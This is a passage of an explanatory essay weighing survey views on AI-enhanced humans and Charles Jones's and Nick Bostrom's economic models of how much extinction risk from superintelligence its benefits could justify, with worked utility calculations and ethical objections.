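In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 71% of Americans supported a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, 72% supported one on robot-human hybrids, and 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers. Most apparently don't like the idea of becoming more intelligent themselves, which suggests that they object to something besides the risk of a separate machine turning on them.

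These figures call for caution because the survey didn't define an "AI-enhanced human" or ask people to assume that enhancement was safe. Some respondents may have pictured a cyborg like RoboCop, and others may have worried about a gap between enhanced people and everyone else. The Sentience Institute suggests the answers may reflect a general fear of advanced AI. Some respondents again seem to have agreed with whatever they read, since 71% supported government regulation to slow AI down, but 37% opposed it when asked whether they were against it. Real support for a ban on enhancement may therefore be lower than 71%.

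People may also simply prefer things as they are. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to check for this. Under the test, someone who thinks more intelligence in the world would be bad should say whether less would be good. Hardly anyone would want the world to lose its cleverest scientists, so the person has to explain why the present amount is about right. A refuser could answer that they care about whether humans still make the decisions, not about how much intelligence there is. This answer is consistent, and it expresses the same preference for self-government as Nkrumah's motto.

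### How much risk would the benefits be worth?

In practice nobody can promise perfect safety, so even someone who wants the benefits has to decide how much danger to accept. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper that a journal published in 2024, the economist Charles Jones weighs faster economic growth against the chance that AI kills everyone.

He starts with how much Americans value staying alive. Economists estimate this from choices such as how much extra pay people want for dangerous work, and a typical figure is about $250,000 for a year of life. The average person consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

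The answer then depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists call the benefit of consumption "utility". With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich someone already is. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility approaches a ceiling.

This example applies Jones's formulas to a single gamble. Suppose you can keep your present consumption or let someone launch a superintelligence that will either kill you at once or permanently multiply your consumption by 100 without changing your lifespan. Death has a utility of 0, and your present life has a utility of 6.

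- With logarithmic utility, the richer life is worth 6 + ln 100, or about 10.6. The gamble is worth taking if the risk of death is below 4.6/10.6, which is about 43%.
- With a coefficient of 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. The richer life is worth 6.99, so the limit is 0.99/6.99, or about 14%.

The table repeats the calculation for other gains and for a coefficient of 3.

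| Consumption multiplied by | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Coefficient of 2 | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certain death | 14% | 8% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, going from ten times today's consumption to unlimited wealth hardly changes the answer. A person with that coefficient already has most of the benefit money can bring and would lose all of it by dying. Jones finds the logarithmic result for unlimited wealth unappealing and notes that economists often assume a coefficient above 1.

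The calculation also overstates the acceptable risk, since it assumes that people would never get richer without AI. In Jones's fuller model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. With a coefficient of 2, the highest acceptable risk in that model is only 4.9%.

Longer lives change the result much more than money does. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people could expect to live 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk in the same model would rise from 4.9% to 29.0%. With a coefficient of 3, it would rise from 1.9% to 26.5%. A second car is worth less to someone than the first, but Jones's model doesn't treat extra years of life this way, apart from giving less weight to the distant future. A person who would be very cautious about a superintelligence that only made them richer could therefore accept a risk of more than one in four if it also let them live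 much longer.

Bostrom gets a far higher figure by assuming longer lives. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could keep their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it increases life expectancy if the chance of immediate death is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If the superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

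He doesn't conclude that anyone should accept a 97% risk. He notes that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining life or die at once. His later models account for this reluctance and for safety improving over time. In many of the cases he considers, he recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before putting it to full use. He counts only the interests of people alive now, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

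Even so, in *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he stands to benefit from Bostrom's medicine sooner than most people, but he worries about surviving to 65.

Jones's results are just as sensitive to the danger as to the benefits. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. Using it for another year makes sense as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. With logarithmic utility, people don't reach that limit until they are 55 times richer, after 40 years and a total risk of about one in three. *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), quotes Jones as calling this result surprising. But if the yearly danger is 2%, the limit falls to five years'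 consumption, and people should never start using AI because a year of life is already worth six.

The answer should also depend on a person's circumstances. In the gamble with a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half the American average could accept a risk of up to 28% for a hundredfold increase, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept at most 7%. Bostrom likewise expects the old, the sick and the poor to have more reason to hurry. A healthy, comfortable young person has more to lose and more time to wait for a safer machine.

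Jones admits that his model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each gives an individual the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction would be much worse, since nobody would be left to have children or remember the dead. Anyone who agrees should accept less risk than his figures suggest. Jones adds that it may be best to wait while research can still make the technology safer.

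Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. But a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, whereas a 70-year-old who accepted a 29% risk for another century of life would impose the same risk on a neighbour's baby. If the neighbour refused and everyone had to wait, the 70-year-old would probably die before the launch.
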